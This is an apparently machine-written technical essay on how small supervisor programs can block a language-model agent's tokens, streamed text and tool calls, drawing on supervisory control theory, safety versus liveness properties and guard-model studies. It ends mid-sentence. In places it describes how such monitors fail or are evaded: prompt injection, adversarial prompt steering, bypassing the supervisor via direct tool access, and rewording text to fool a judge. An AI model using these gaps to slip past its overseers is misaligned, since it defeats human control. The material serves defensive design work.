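# What a Small Supervisor Can Guarantee About the Outputs of a Large Language Model

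## The model, the supervisor and what counts as a guarantee

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering that studies how one program, the supervisor, can keep another system within set limits by forbidding some of that system's next steps. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham founded it in the 1980s for factories, traffic and communication networks. It now has a new application in large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. A developer who lets a model send email or move money can put a much smaller program between the model and the outside world that can block the model's proposed actions. The theory lets the developer work out which limits such a program can enforce, and how much useful behaviour it must also block to enforce them.

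### How a model produces text and actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A sampling routine draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

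P(x₁, …, xₜ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) describes the sampling step with a softmax, a formula that uses an exponential to turn the model's raw scores into probabilities. Because an exponential is never exactly zero, training can make a token extremely unlikely but cannot rule it out under plain sampling. A small program placed just before the sampling routine can rule tokens out with a token mask, a list of forbidden next tokens whose probabilities it sets to zero.

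An agent is a language model whose text can have effects because a surrounding program treats some of that text as requests to use tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement for Claude models. The developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model emits a structured request, such as a transfer with a recipient and an amount. The developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Because the model does not run the operation itself, a supervisor can check the request before it is executed. The developer cannot always add this check. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists web search as a tool that Anthropic executes, so the developer's code cannot refuse an individual call before it runs.

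### Plant and supervisor

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. In Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), the plant is anything that generates a sequence of events, and the theory tracks their order but not their timing. A simple plant from their survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), is a machine that is idle, working or down, with four events that move it between those states. Some events are controllable, meaning a supervisor can block them. Others, such as a breakdown or a lost network packet, are uncontrollable.

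A supervisor is a rule f that maps the sequence of events so far, w, to f(w), the set of events that may come next. This set must always contain every uncontrollable event. After w, an event can happen exactly when the plant can produce it and f(w) contains it, so the supervisor cannot add events of its own. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) explains that the field adopted the word "supervisor" for this reason, since "controller" conventionally means something that forces events to happen.

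A program that can only block can easily be safe by blocking everything it can. A supervisor should therefore be maximally permissive, which means that it blocks nothing that some other safe supervisor could have allowed. It should also be nonblocking, which here means that the supervised system can still finish its task from every state it can reach. The specification is the set of allowed event sequences, and no supervisor can enforce it as it stands if an uncontrollable event can turn an allowed sequence into a forbidden one.

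Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each animal has its own one-way doors, and the supervisor can shut all of them except one of the cat's. The two must never share a room, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. There are 25 combinations of positions, but the maximally permissive supervisor needs only two states. While both animals are in their starting rooms, each has a door open. Once one leaves, the other is shut in until the first returns. A supervisor can be far smaller than its plant because it only has to store what affects which actions it blocks next.

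For a language model, the plant is the model together with its tools and surroundings, and an event may be a token, a piece of text, a tool call or a tool result. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply the theory to an agent that releases software. Their design treats the agent's own calls as controllable, and tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents as uncontrollable. They also note that a blocked event in a factory does not occur, whereas an agent receives the refusal as an error message and may try again, which requires another run of the model. The supervisor's decisions thus become part of the plant's input, and a rule that blocks as little as possible at each step can cause more refusals over a whole task than a stricter one.

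Other researchers apply control theory to language models but use the same terms to study a different question, which is what outputs a prompt, the text given to a model, can steer it to. In their work the prompt is the control input, and a model is "controllable" if prompts can drive it to any output in some range. Soatto and colleagues argue that a skilled adversary could steer a chatbot to any meaningful state, though they add that a designer can build safeguards into the sampling step. Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested models of 7 and 40 billion parameters on passages from Wikipedia. By adding at most ten tokens, they could make the model output the correct next token over 97% of the time, and four or fewer were enough to turn some of the least likely tokens into the most likely. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, found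 control more fragile. They asked three small models for stories of a given formality, and one of the three could not cover the range even with five worked examples and five turns of feedback. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey the wider field. Someone building a supervisor does not need to settle how steerable a model is, but these experiments are a reason to account for outputs even if they are improbable under ordinary prompts.

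### An email and payments assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works with an example that is simple enough to reason about and still contains most of the difficulties. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends an email to a recipient and one that transfers an amount of money. It has three policies to keep:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
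- Its transfers to any one recipient never add up to more than a cap c in a single day.
- After the user revokes access, it sends nothing further.

Each of these is a safety property, which means that every violation can be identified after finitely many events. Suppose the cap is 500 and the assistant transfers 300 and then 250 to the same person on the same day. The second transfer breaks the policy, whatever happens next. Such a sequence is called a bad prefix, and the supervisor must refuse the step that would complete one.

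The revocation policy needs one bit of memory to record whether the user has revoked access. The transfer cap needs a running total for each recipient and day, and the supervisor allows a transfer of v only if the total so far plus v is at most c. Both checks are exact if the records are trustworthy. For instance, Ray has a trusted clock attach the day to each transfer, so the date doesn't depend on the model's text.

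The policy on personal data is harder to enforce. Looking up a recipient in a list is exact, but deciding whether a paragraph contains personal data depends on its meaning, and in practice this is left to a fallible judge. The judge is often a guard model, a classifier (usually a smaller language model) that decides whether a text or an action breaks a policy. Its miss rate is the share of violations it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of compliant outputs or actions it blocks. Blocking every email to an unapproved recipient would enforce the policy exactly without a judge, but it would also block harmless emails, such as a message to a new plumber.

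### What "small" means

A supervisor can be small in memory, in computation or in what it knows about the model, and being small in one respect does not make it small in the others.

The supervisor's memory is the information it keeps from one event to the next. The maze needs two states and the revocation policy one bit, while the memory needed for the transfer cap's totals grows with the number of recipients. Some rules can't be enforced with any fixed number of states. Gu and Zhu discuss the rule that deployments may never outnumber approvals, which a supervisor can enforce with a single counter. This rule allows n deployments after n approvals but not after fewer, so the supervisor must be in a different state for every n. No finite number of states is enough unless someone limits the number of approvals in advance.

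Computation per step is the work the supervisor does at each event while the agent waits. Gu and Zhu compute all the decisions beforehand, so at run time their supervisor only looks up the current state in a table. This moves the computation to the design stage, where it can be enormous. In the standard illustration, from Wonham and colleagues, ten machines with five states each make a joint plant of about ten million states. A guard model, by contrast, may need no such design computation and no memory between calls, but it runs a neural network at every event.

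An external supervisor typically has no access to a model's weights and no explanation of why the model proposed something, and it may see only the tool calls, not the conversation behind them. Not knowing the model does no harm when enforcing rules about order and quantity, because the supervisor checks each proposal against its own records. Missing events are more serious, because Wonham and colleagues report that when the supervisor cannot see every event, there is in general no longer a single most permissive solution.

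Some judgements of meaning are impossible without context. Ray built pairs of identical tool calls in which the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted text returned by a tool in the other. A judge that sees only the action cannot do better than chance on these pairs, however large it is. Given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as more suspicious in about 97% of pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model with the same context did so in only 56%, so context was necessary but not sufficient in this test.

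### Three kinds of guarantee

The strongest claim a builder can make is that a policy holds on every run. Gu and Zhu prove that the supervised system never enters a forbidden state, whatever sequence of calls the model proposes and whatever the environment does in between. This guarantee is not probabilistic. It holds even under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, because the proof assumes nothing about what the model will propose.

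What the proof covers, however, is a formal model of the system. It carries over to the running software only under four assumptions, and the email assistant shows how each could fail:

- The supervisor's records must be right at the start. They are wrong if it starts up believing that it has access which the user has already revoked.
- Its records must follow what really happens. They do not if the software books a transfer under the wrong recipient.
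- Every unsafe situation must count as forbidden in the formal model. If the policy is about people but the totals are per account number, someone with two accounts can receive twice the cap.
- Nothing may bypass the supervisor. An agent that can reach the bank directly from a command line bypasses it, and so does a revocation that the supervisor never hears about.

Even when all four hold, the guarantee covers only which actions occur, in what order and how often. Gu and Zhu leave the content of a permitted action, such as the text of an email, to a separate check that they do not analyse.

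A fallible judge can support a weaker claim, that violations occur with at most a stated probability under stated assumptions. Ray considers an episode, one complete run of a task, with H judged steps. If the builder uses a sample of known violations to set the judge's threshold so that its expected miss rate is at most δ/H, then the chance that an episode contains a violation is at most δ. The main assumption is exchangeability: violations in the sample and in real use must behave as if they came from the same shuffled pack. An attacker who rewords text to fool the judge breaks this assumption. Cheng and colleagues similarly warn that their bounds on steering do not transfer to a new distribution of inputs. Ray's probability is also averaged over possible samples and episodes, so the bound may not hold for a particular threshold.

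The third kind of claim is an error rate measured in a test. Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a guard model, and successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 while the guard blocked 78% of the agent's calls. A confidence interval around such a figure accounts only for chance variation among similar episodes, not for a different agent, a different mix of tasks or an attacker who has studied the guard. Ray reserves the word "certified" for guarantees that hold on every run, given exact answers to the questions the policy depends on, and for probability bounds with explicit assumptions. A measured rate is still useful evidence, and it may be the only evidence a builder has for a policy like the one on personal data.

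## Deciding what can be blocked and which properties blocking can enforce

A builder must first choose where to put the supervisor. Its position determines which events it can block, and some policies cannot be enforced from some positions, however good the supervisor is.

### Four places to intervene

A supervisor can act before the model emits a token, before the user receives a piece of streamed text, before the user receives a whole answer, or before a tool runs.

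| Position | What the supervisor can examine | What it can no longer undo | What it cannot block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each token | The text so far and the candidate next tokens | Tokens the user has already received | The prompt; a length limit that cuts the text off |
| Before each piece of streamed text | The text so far, including one unreleased piece | Pieces the user has already received | The same, and whatever the user does with earlier pieces |
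| Before the whole answer | The complete answer | Earlier answers, and tool calls made while writing this one | The user's next message |
| Before each tool call | The operation, its inputs and the supervisor's own records | Calls that have already run | Tool results, incoming messages, other people's actions, the clock |

Masking tokens gives the finest control, since a forbidden token never enters the text. But one token carries very little meaning, so masking suits rules about form better than rules about content. Running a guard model at every token also adds a long delay. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the delays for a guard with 4 billion parameters that takes 36 milliseconds per check, on answers averaging 160 tokens split into 16 sentence-like pieces. Checking only the finished answer would add 36 milliseconds, but there would be no verdict until the model had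 stopped writing. Pausing for a check after every piece would add 576 milliseconds, and pausing after every token would add nearly six seconds.

Yu and colleagues' design avoids most of this waiting by having the model write the next piece into a hidden buffer while the guard checks the previous one. Writing ten tokens usually takes more than 36 milliseconds, so the checks finish in time and the total delay stays at 36 milliseconds for models writing up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the delay rises to about 100 milliseconds.

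Partial text is also harder to judge than complete text. Yu and colleagues ran two guard models designed for complete answers, WildGuard-7B and Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, on answers that grew sentence by sentence. On their own benchmark, each guard wrongly flagged about 45% of the safe answers at some point. SentGuard, which they trained on both unfinished and finished answers, wrongly flagged 7.4% on average across five benchmarks.

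Tool calls are easier to check than prose because they have a fixed structure, but some of their effects cannot be undone. In an example from *Atomix* (2026), an agent booking a trip can get a refund on the flight hold and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot unsend the confirmation email. *Atomix* therefore separates running a tool from settling its effects. Checking calls before they run need not make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which such checks raised task success, because the blocked calls would have silently corrupted records and left the task beyond repair. However, the runtime monitors covered in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) guarantee only the next step or the next few, and stopping individual unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely.

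The tool call is the natural place to intervene for the email and payments assistant, because the assistant's policies concern the emails it sends and the payments it makes. Adding up transfers with a token mask would be awkward.

### Checking text before release

Streaming and tool calls share a problem. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that a product using an ordinary guard model must either hold back the answer until the check finishes, which makes the user wait, or display text before then and risk the user reading something harmful.

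The order of checking and releasing therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the check. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a loop for policies made of text patterns. The monitor takes the next piece, evaluates the policy on all the text including that piece, and releases the piece only if the policy still holds. A monitor that releases each piece before checking it may find the same violations, but only after the user has received them.

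In Frost's example, a policy forbids a text from containing both the word "color" and the word "shape". The text arrives in four pieces: "color", then "s" and a space, then "color" and a space, then "shape". The first piece looks like the word "color", but the second turns it into "colors", which does not count. The third piece counts as the word "color" because it ends with a space. The fourth piece would complete the violation, so the monitor withholds it, and the user sees only "colors color".

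The model might have been about to write "shapes", which would have been allowed. Frost's policy applies to the text as it stands at each release point, so blocking here is correct by definition. But if "shapes" had arrived as one piece, the monitor would have released it, so the verdict on a text can depend on where the pieces divide.

Frost proves that a monitor which stores its progress through each pattern makes the same decisions as one that rescans the whole text each time a new piece arrives. The two agreed in all 101,653 test cases. Frost is the founder and chief technology officer of the company that makes the system, and nobody outside the company had repeated the tests. The result applies to a short list of declared patterns, which a paraphrase does not match.

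If the supervisor withholds only the last piece of a forbidden string, the user still receives the earlier pieces. If the string is a password, the user may already have all of it except the final characters. To prevent that, the supervisor has to hold back any text that could be the beginning of a listed string until the next characters show whether it is.

A guard model can flag harm after the user has already seen some or all of it. SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but if the harm was in the first sentence and the guard reacted only at the second, the buffer had already released the first. Kavumba and colleagues tested their own guard on 813 unsafe answers and counted a reaction as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence. The guard flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Unless a buffer holds the sentence, the user may have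 read most of it even when the guard reacts on time.

Kavumba and colleagues try to react earlier by forecasting. For a prompt x and a partial answer y, their guard estimates

V(x, y) = the expected harmfulness of the completed answer, averaged over likely continuations of y.

Each training target is the mean score that another guard model gave to 16 continuations from a given point, four by each of four models. A high score can stop an answer before anything harmful appears in it. It also stops some answers that would have turned out harmless, since a text with mostly harmful continuations may still have a harmless one.

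### Why halting enforces only safety properties

To determine which policies a blocker can enforce exactly, we assume that it correctly answers every question about the events so far. A run is a finite or infinite sequence of events, and a property is a set P of allowed runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a bad prefix, a finite beginning u such that no continuation of u is in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of events has some continuation in P, so nothing that has happened so far can rule out compliance. For example, "The agent eventually writes an audit record" is a liveness property, because an agent that has not yet written one still might.

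Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work in this way. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, and the argument rests on what a monitor has to go on:

- It observes one run, so the policy must classify each run by itself, without comparing it with others.
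- It does not know the future, and the program may stop at any moment. It therefore cannot tolerate an unacceptable sequence in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

Every violation of a policy that meets these conditions has a bad prefix, so the policy is by definition a safety property. Schneider illustrates the limit with a sale. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot guarantee that the customer gets the service, because the seller can stop.

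Schneider's result also means that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so a builder can write the assistant's transfer cap and its revocation rule as separate small programs. A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces any looser policy that the stricter one implies, though it stops some runs that comply with the looser one. Builders rely on this whenever they can't enforce the policy they want.

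### Events the supervisor can observe but not stop

An enforceable property must be a safety property, but not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because every violation shows after a finite time, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, since time keeps passing. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit.

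Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into an exact condition by separating controllable from uncontrollable events. A monitor can enforce a policy exactly when all three of the following hold:

- Every violating run has a bad prefix that does not end in an uncontrollable event. This includes runs that break off at the moment of violation.
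- An algorithm can decide, for any finite sequence, whether some allowed run begins with it.
- The policy allows the empty run, in which nothing happens.

They compare two rules about time. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can observe both and block a login that would break the rule. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request. Three ticks of the clock after a request, a delivery could still arrive in time, so the monitor has no reason to block anything. If no delivery arrives before the next tick, that tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot block it.

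The assistant's revocation policy resembles the login rule. The supervisor cannot control when the user revokes access, but every violation ends with the assistant sending something, which the supervisor can block. Blocking cannot enforce a promise that the assistant will answer every customer within an hour, which is like the delivery rule.

Basin and colleagues also show that software can test their condition automatically for policies written as finite-state machines. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods can take time exponential in the size of the policy. For policies that need a stack, such as a requirement to undo steps in reverse order, no general algorithm exists. The 2026 paper *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* restates the corresponding result in supervisory control theory, that a supervisor can produce exactly the specified behaviour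 if and only if the specification is controllable and observable. The observability condition covers supervisors that miss some events.

### What a supervisor gains by holding actions back

Schneider's monitors must accept each step or halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful kind, called an edit automaton, which can also suppress actions and insert its own. Its most useful ability is to hold back a doubtful sequence while reporting to the program that each step has succeeded, then carry out the whole sequence once it becomes acceptable. Databases handle transactions in much the same way. A supervisor that buffers output like this still only blocks and delays, since it releases only what the model proposed.

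A monitor that can hold actions back and release them later can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings satisfy it. The monitor releases every action up to the latest acceptable point, where the run so far satisfies the property, and holds the rest. If the whole run satisfies the property, there is always another acceptable point, so the monitor eventually releases every action. If it doesn't, there is a last acceptable point, and the monitor never releases anything after it. The method works for any renewal property that a program can check on finite sequences, provided that the property allows doing nothing. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, including the rule that an agent that does anything must eventually write an audit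 record.

A monitor still cannot enforce some reasonable policies. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If a program always opens the next resource before closing the previous one, it closes every resource eventually, but at least one is always open. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where releasing the held actions would satisfy the rule.

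The larger obstacle for agents is that many actions cannot be delayed. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, inspect what the program does with it and then decide that the email was never sent. Recent systems for agents therefore delay only the actions they can. *Cordon* (2026) holds back a call's external effects until it has checked the whole transaction. Once an effect has left the system, it can only be recorded or compensated for. *CoAgent* (2026), which coordinates several agents, requires each tool to come with a script that reverses it. Outgoing mail and payments have no such script, so the system refuses them until the agents ahead in the order have committed their work.

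### Ray's theorem for irreversible tool calls

Ray asks which properties a supervisor can enforce when it cannot hold tool calls back and release them later. The supervisor, which Ray calls a gate, must decide on each proposed call before it runs, and a call that has run is final. Ray requires the gate to be sound, meaning that the calls that run never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. The gate must also be transparent, meaning that if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, it lets each one through immediately and unaltered.

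The gate in Ray's Theorem 1 has a fixed set of internal states, a fixed number of memory slots and counters attached to keys such as a recipient's name. It may also put a fixed list of questions to an oracle that always answers correctly. The theorem states that such a gate can enforce a policy P, provided P allows at least one run, if and only if

1. P is a safety property, and
2. a machine of the same kind can recognise the good prefixes of P, meaning the finite sequences that contain no violation.

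One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the machine that recognises good prefixes alongside the agent, and blocks any call that would take the machine into a bad state. A blocked call has no external effect, so the machine stays in the same state. The calls that run therefore always form a good prefix, which makes the gate sound. The gate is also transparent, because an agent's compliant calls never take the machine into a bad state and so are never blocked.

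Conversely, any policy that a gate can enforce meets both conditions. For the first, suppose a gate enforces a policy P that is not a safety property. Then some infinite run x₁, x₂, x₃, … violates P although none of its finite beginnings is a bad prefix, so for every t some compliant run starts with x₁, …, xₜ. Now let the agent propose x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. When it proposes xₜ, the gate receives the same history and proposal as in that compliant run, where transparency requires it to allow xₜ, so it must allow xₜ here too. The gate therefore allows every step of a run that violates P, which contradicts soundness. For the second condition, the required machine runs the gate on each call of a finite sequence in turn and rejects the sequence if the gate refuses a call. The sequences it does not reject are exactly the good prefixes.

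Ray's counterexample is the policy that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it interferes with any agent that would have confirmed it afterward, and such an agent is compliant. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and the payment is final. Substituting a different action also interferes with the compliant agent, and substituting an equivalent payment changes nothing. Randomizing the decision does not help either, because transparency requires the gate to allow each compliant step with probability one, so the same proof applies.

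An edit automaton can enforce this policy by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. This works if the confirmation is, for example, a second approval from the user, but not if it is the bank's receipt, which will never arrive while the payment is held. If each confirmation belongs to a particular payment and payments overlap, the policy has the same structure as the rule about opening and closing resources, so releasing the actions in their original order is not enough.

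The theorem leaves out the retries that a refusal can prompt. It also assumes the oracle's answers are correct, which is reasonable for the transfer cap but not for personal data.

### Five policies classified

The rule that the output must not contain any string on a given list is a safety property. The bad prefix ends with the last character of the listed string, and the supervisor needs only enough memory to track how much of each listed string the latest text matches. Blocking enforces the rule exactly if the supervisor checks the text before it is released.

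A requirement that the output be complete, valid JSON, a common text format for structured data, combines safety and liveness properties. Part of it is a safety property because some errors, such as starting with a closing bracket, cannot be repaired by adding more text. An opening bracket with nothing after it is not yet valid, but it could become so. A supervisor at the token level can treat the end-of-text token as an event and block it until the JSON is complete, which makes "the model never ends its answer on incomplete JSON" a safety property too. The requirement that the model finish at all is a liveness property. A model can keep adding items to a list until it reaches a length limit, and the supervisor cannot block that cut-off. The supervisor can instead withhold the whole answer until it is valid, so that the user receives either complete JSON or nothing.

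The requirement that every payment is eventually confirmed is a liveness property, since a missing confirmation could still come. The practical remedy is to replace it with a safety property. If the confirmation can come before the payment, the rule becomes "no payment without a prior confirmation", and the supervisor only needs a record of unused confirmations to enforce it. If the confirmation can only come afterwards, the supervisor can block new payments while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This doesn't ensure that every payment is confirmed, but it limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment at a time.

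Whether a system satisfies "the output reveals nothing about a secret" cannot be determined from a single run, because it depends on what the system would have output had the secret been different. Suppose an assistant that knows a patient's diagnosis replies "I can't discuss that". The reply reveals nothing if the assistant would give it whatever the diagnosis, but it reveals a great deal if the assistant gives it only when the diagnosis is serious. A monitor cannot distinguish these cases because it has no access to the other runs. Schneider points out that removing runs from a system can also create a violation of such a policy where there was none. For example, a filter that blocks an answer only when it contains the secret can leak, because the block then reveals something about the secret.

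A supervisor can still enforce a stricter policy. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This policy is a safety property and needs two states. It blocks many harmless messages, but the supervisor only has to track whether the program has read a file, not what the file contains.

Politeness on average also concerns many runs at once. A high average can include some rude answers, so no single answer violates the policy. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example from cryptography, a requirement that the keys used across all runs be evenly distributed. The builder can substitute either of two policies. The first requires a minimum politeness score for every answer, which guarantees the average but blocks answers that the original policy would have allowed. The second treats the whole history of the service as one long run and requires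 that the running average of the scores never fall below a threshold, such as 0.8. This is a safety property of that history, and the supervisor can enforce it by blocking any answer that would pull the average too low. The limit of the average over an endless future is not a safety property, because later answers can always make up for a bad start. Both substitutes need a way to score politeness, and they guarantee only those scores, which users might not agree with.

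## Testing controllability and computing the most permissive supervisor

When blocking cannot enforce a policy, the builder has to settle for a stricter one. In the examples so far, someone found the stricter policy, such as asking for the confirmation before the payment, by thinking about the case. If the builder can write down what the plant can do, they can use supervisory control theory to calculate the policy instead. The theory provides a test of whether a supervisor can enforce a specification as it stands and, if the test fails, an algorithm for finding the largest part of the specification that a supervisor can enforce.

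### The controllability condition

Let L be the set of all finite event sequences that the plant can produce, and let K be the specification, a subset of L. K̄ is the set of all beginnings of sequences in K, including the complete sequences. Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events, and K̄Σᵤ contains every sequence made by adding one uncontrollable event to the end of a sequence in K̄. The specification K is controllable if

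K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

A specification K is controllable if every sequence that complies so far still complies after any uncontrollable event the plant could produce next. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (Felli, Yadav and Sardina, 2016) gives the example of a machine that may break down while it is on, after which its user either repairs or dismantles it. The specification "nobody dismantles the machine" is controllable because only the user can violate it, but "the machine never breaks down" is not.

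Ramadge and Wonham proved that, if K is nonempty and prefix-closed, a supervisor can make the plant produce exactly K if and only if K is controllable. Prefix-closed means that K contains every beginning of its own sequences. The behaviour of any supervised system is nonempty because it includes the empty sequence, in which nothing has happened yet, and prefix-closed because a system that has produced a sequence has also produced all of its beginnings.

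To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a supervisor achieves exactly K and the plant can produce the uncontrollable event u after some sequence s in K. The supervisor has to permit u, so the supervised plant can produce s followed by u. That sequence must therefore be in K.

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose that K is controllable. Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, defines a supervisor that, after each s in K, blocks exactly the controllable events that would take the plant out of K. The empty sequence is in K. After any s in K, the next event is either uncontrollable or a controllable event that the supervisor did not block. The longer sequence is in K in the first case by the condition, and in the second by the definition of the supervisor. The plant therefore never leaves K. It can still produce all of K, because the supervisor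 never blocks an event that keeps the plant in K.

A program can test controllability when the plant and the specification are both finite-state machines. It runs them together and checks, for every pair of states they can reach, that the specification permits each uncontrollable event the plant could produce. With m plant states and n specification states, the work grows in proportion to mn.

### The largest controllable part

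A specification K that fails the test may still have parts that pass it. Suppose K₁ and K₂ are two controllable parts of K. Their union allows every sequence that is in either of them, so the events so far must form the beginning of a sequence in K₁ or K₂. If they form the beginning of a sequence in K₁, they still do after an uncontrollable event, because K₁ is controllable. The same is true of K₂, so the union is also controllable.

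This argument works for any number of parts, so combining all the controllable parts of K gives a controllable part that contains all the others. This is the supremal controllable sublanguage, and the supervisor that enforces it is maximally permissive. If this sublanguage is empty, the plant can leave K even when the supervisor blocks everything it can. Ramadge and Wonham warn that a single best solution is far from guaranteed in control problems. For instance, there may be none when messages between the plant and the supervisor are delayed.

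Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* gives an algorithm for computing the largest controllable part of a specification. The algorithm starts with the whole specification, removes whatever violates controllability, and repeats this on what is left until nothing changes. For finite-state machines with m and n states, it needs at most mn rounds.

If the specification only forbids certain states, the algorithm works backwards from them. It deletes the forbidden states, then every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, and repeats the second step until there are no more such states. Cai illustrates this with a warehouse robot that traffic lights can stop at some crossings but not at others. One area is harmless in itself, but from there the robot can drive into a danger zone and no light can stop it. The supervisor has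 to treat that area as unsafe and stop the robot before it enters the area.

### A software rollout worked by hand

A reduced version of the software-release agent in Gu and Zhu is small enough to solve on paper. The agent can start the rollout of a new version, which goes live when the deployment service has finished installing it. An incident can freeze all releases at any time before that, and no version may go live after a freeze. The supervisor can block "start" but not "incident" or "go live". A run that the agent abandons counts as finished, so the supervisor does not have to ensure that a version can still go live.

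The plant has six states, and exactly one sequence of events leads to each.

| State | Events that lead there | Result if the rollout goes live by itself | Result if going live requires "confirm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | None | Kept; "start" blocked | Kept |
| Rolling out | start | Removed second | Kept |
| Live | start, go live | Kept, but out of reach | Kept |
| Frozen | incident | Kept | Kept |
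| Frozen while rolling out | start, incident | Removed first | Kept; "confirm" blocked |
| Live after a freeze | start, incident, go live | Forbidden | Forbidden |

L therefore contains six sequences, and K contains all of them except the last. K is not controllable because "start, incident" is in K, and adding the uncontrollable event "go live" produces a sequence that is in L but not in K.

We find the largest controllable part by working backwards from the forbidden state. "Go live" leads there from "frozen while rolling out", and the supervisor can't block it, so we remove "frozen while rolling out". "Incident" leads to that state from "rolling out" and can't be blocked either, so we remove "rolling out" too. "Start" leads from "idle" to "rolling out", but the supervisor can block "start", so "idle" stays. The only sequences left are the empty one and "incident". The supervisor must never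 allow "start", even though most rollouts might finish without an incident, because it can't block anything once a rollout has begun.

Now suppose the deployment service installs the new version but waits for a further call, "confirm", before putting it live, and the supervisor can block this call. The system can now enter the forbidden state only if "confirm" is called during a freeze, so the supervisor blocks only that call, and only during freezes. All five compliant sequences remain possible. No improvement to the supervisor alone could have achieved this. The calculation shows where the deployment service needs to change, because the first state it removes is the one in which a rollout is under way and nobody can stop it.

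An abort button is a less reliable remedy. Gu and Zhu's fuller model includes an abort call, but as long as the rollout goes live by itself, no safe supervisor can permit a deployment, because the rollout may finish before the abort. That would change if the abort always came first. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, study supervisors that can also force certain events to happen before any others. Such a supervisor can enforce some specifications that are not controllable, provided that at each point either no uncontrollable event leaves the specification or the supervisor can force an event that stays inside it. A builder who relies on this has to be sure that the forced event will come first.

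### Keeping a way to finish

Suppose we keep "confirm" but count only a live release as finished. A nonblocking supervisor must then keep a live release reachable from every state the system can enter. Nothing leads out of "frozen", and the only way out of "frozen while rolling out" is forbidden, so the algorithm removes both states. The supervisor cannot block "incident", which leads to them from "idle" and "rolling out", so the algorithm removes those two states as well. One of them is the initial state, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

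Deleting a dead end can leave another state with an uncontrollable event that leads to a deleted state. That state must then be deleted too, which can cut off the only way to finish from yet another state. So the algorithm alternates between removing unsafe states and removing dead ends until neither changes anything. If the starting state remains, the supervisor that permits every controllable step that stays within the remaining states is safe, nonblocking and maximally permissive. Otherwise, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

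In the example, adding an event "thaw", which ends a freeze and makes going live permissible again, is enough. A live release is then reachable from all five allowed states, and the supervisor again blocks only "confirm" during a freeze. The supervisor cannot cause a thaw, but nonblocking requires only that the run can finish, so a release may still wait forever if nobody lifts the freeze.

The requirement to finish also limits how far a builder can divide the work. For prefix-closed specifications, Ramadge and Wonham show that a builder can compute the largest controllable part of each policy separately and permit only what all the resulting supervisors permit. This gives the same result as a single joint calculation. But two supervisors that are each nonblocking can block the system when combined. If one requires the security scan before the tests and the other requires the tests before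 the scan, each alone leaves the release possible, but together they prevent both checks. A builder who writes the transfer cap and the revocation rule as separate programs must still check that the assistant can finish its tasks under both.

### Approvals that are spent

Gu and Zhu apply this method to agents by placing a program, which they call an execution harness, between the model and its tools. The harness represents the situation as a Petri net, a diagram of places that hold marks and transitions that move them. Each transition stands for an action or an outside event and can occur only if the places it takes marks from hold enough of them. The state of the net, called the marking, is the number of marks in each place.

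An approval is a mark that a deployment uses up. If the net starts with M₀ unspent approvals, then after any sequence of events the number remaining is

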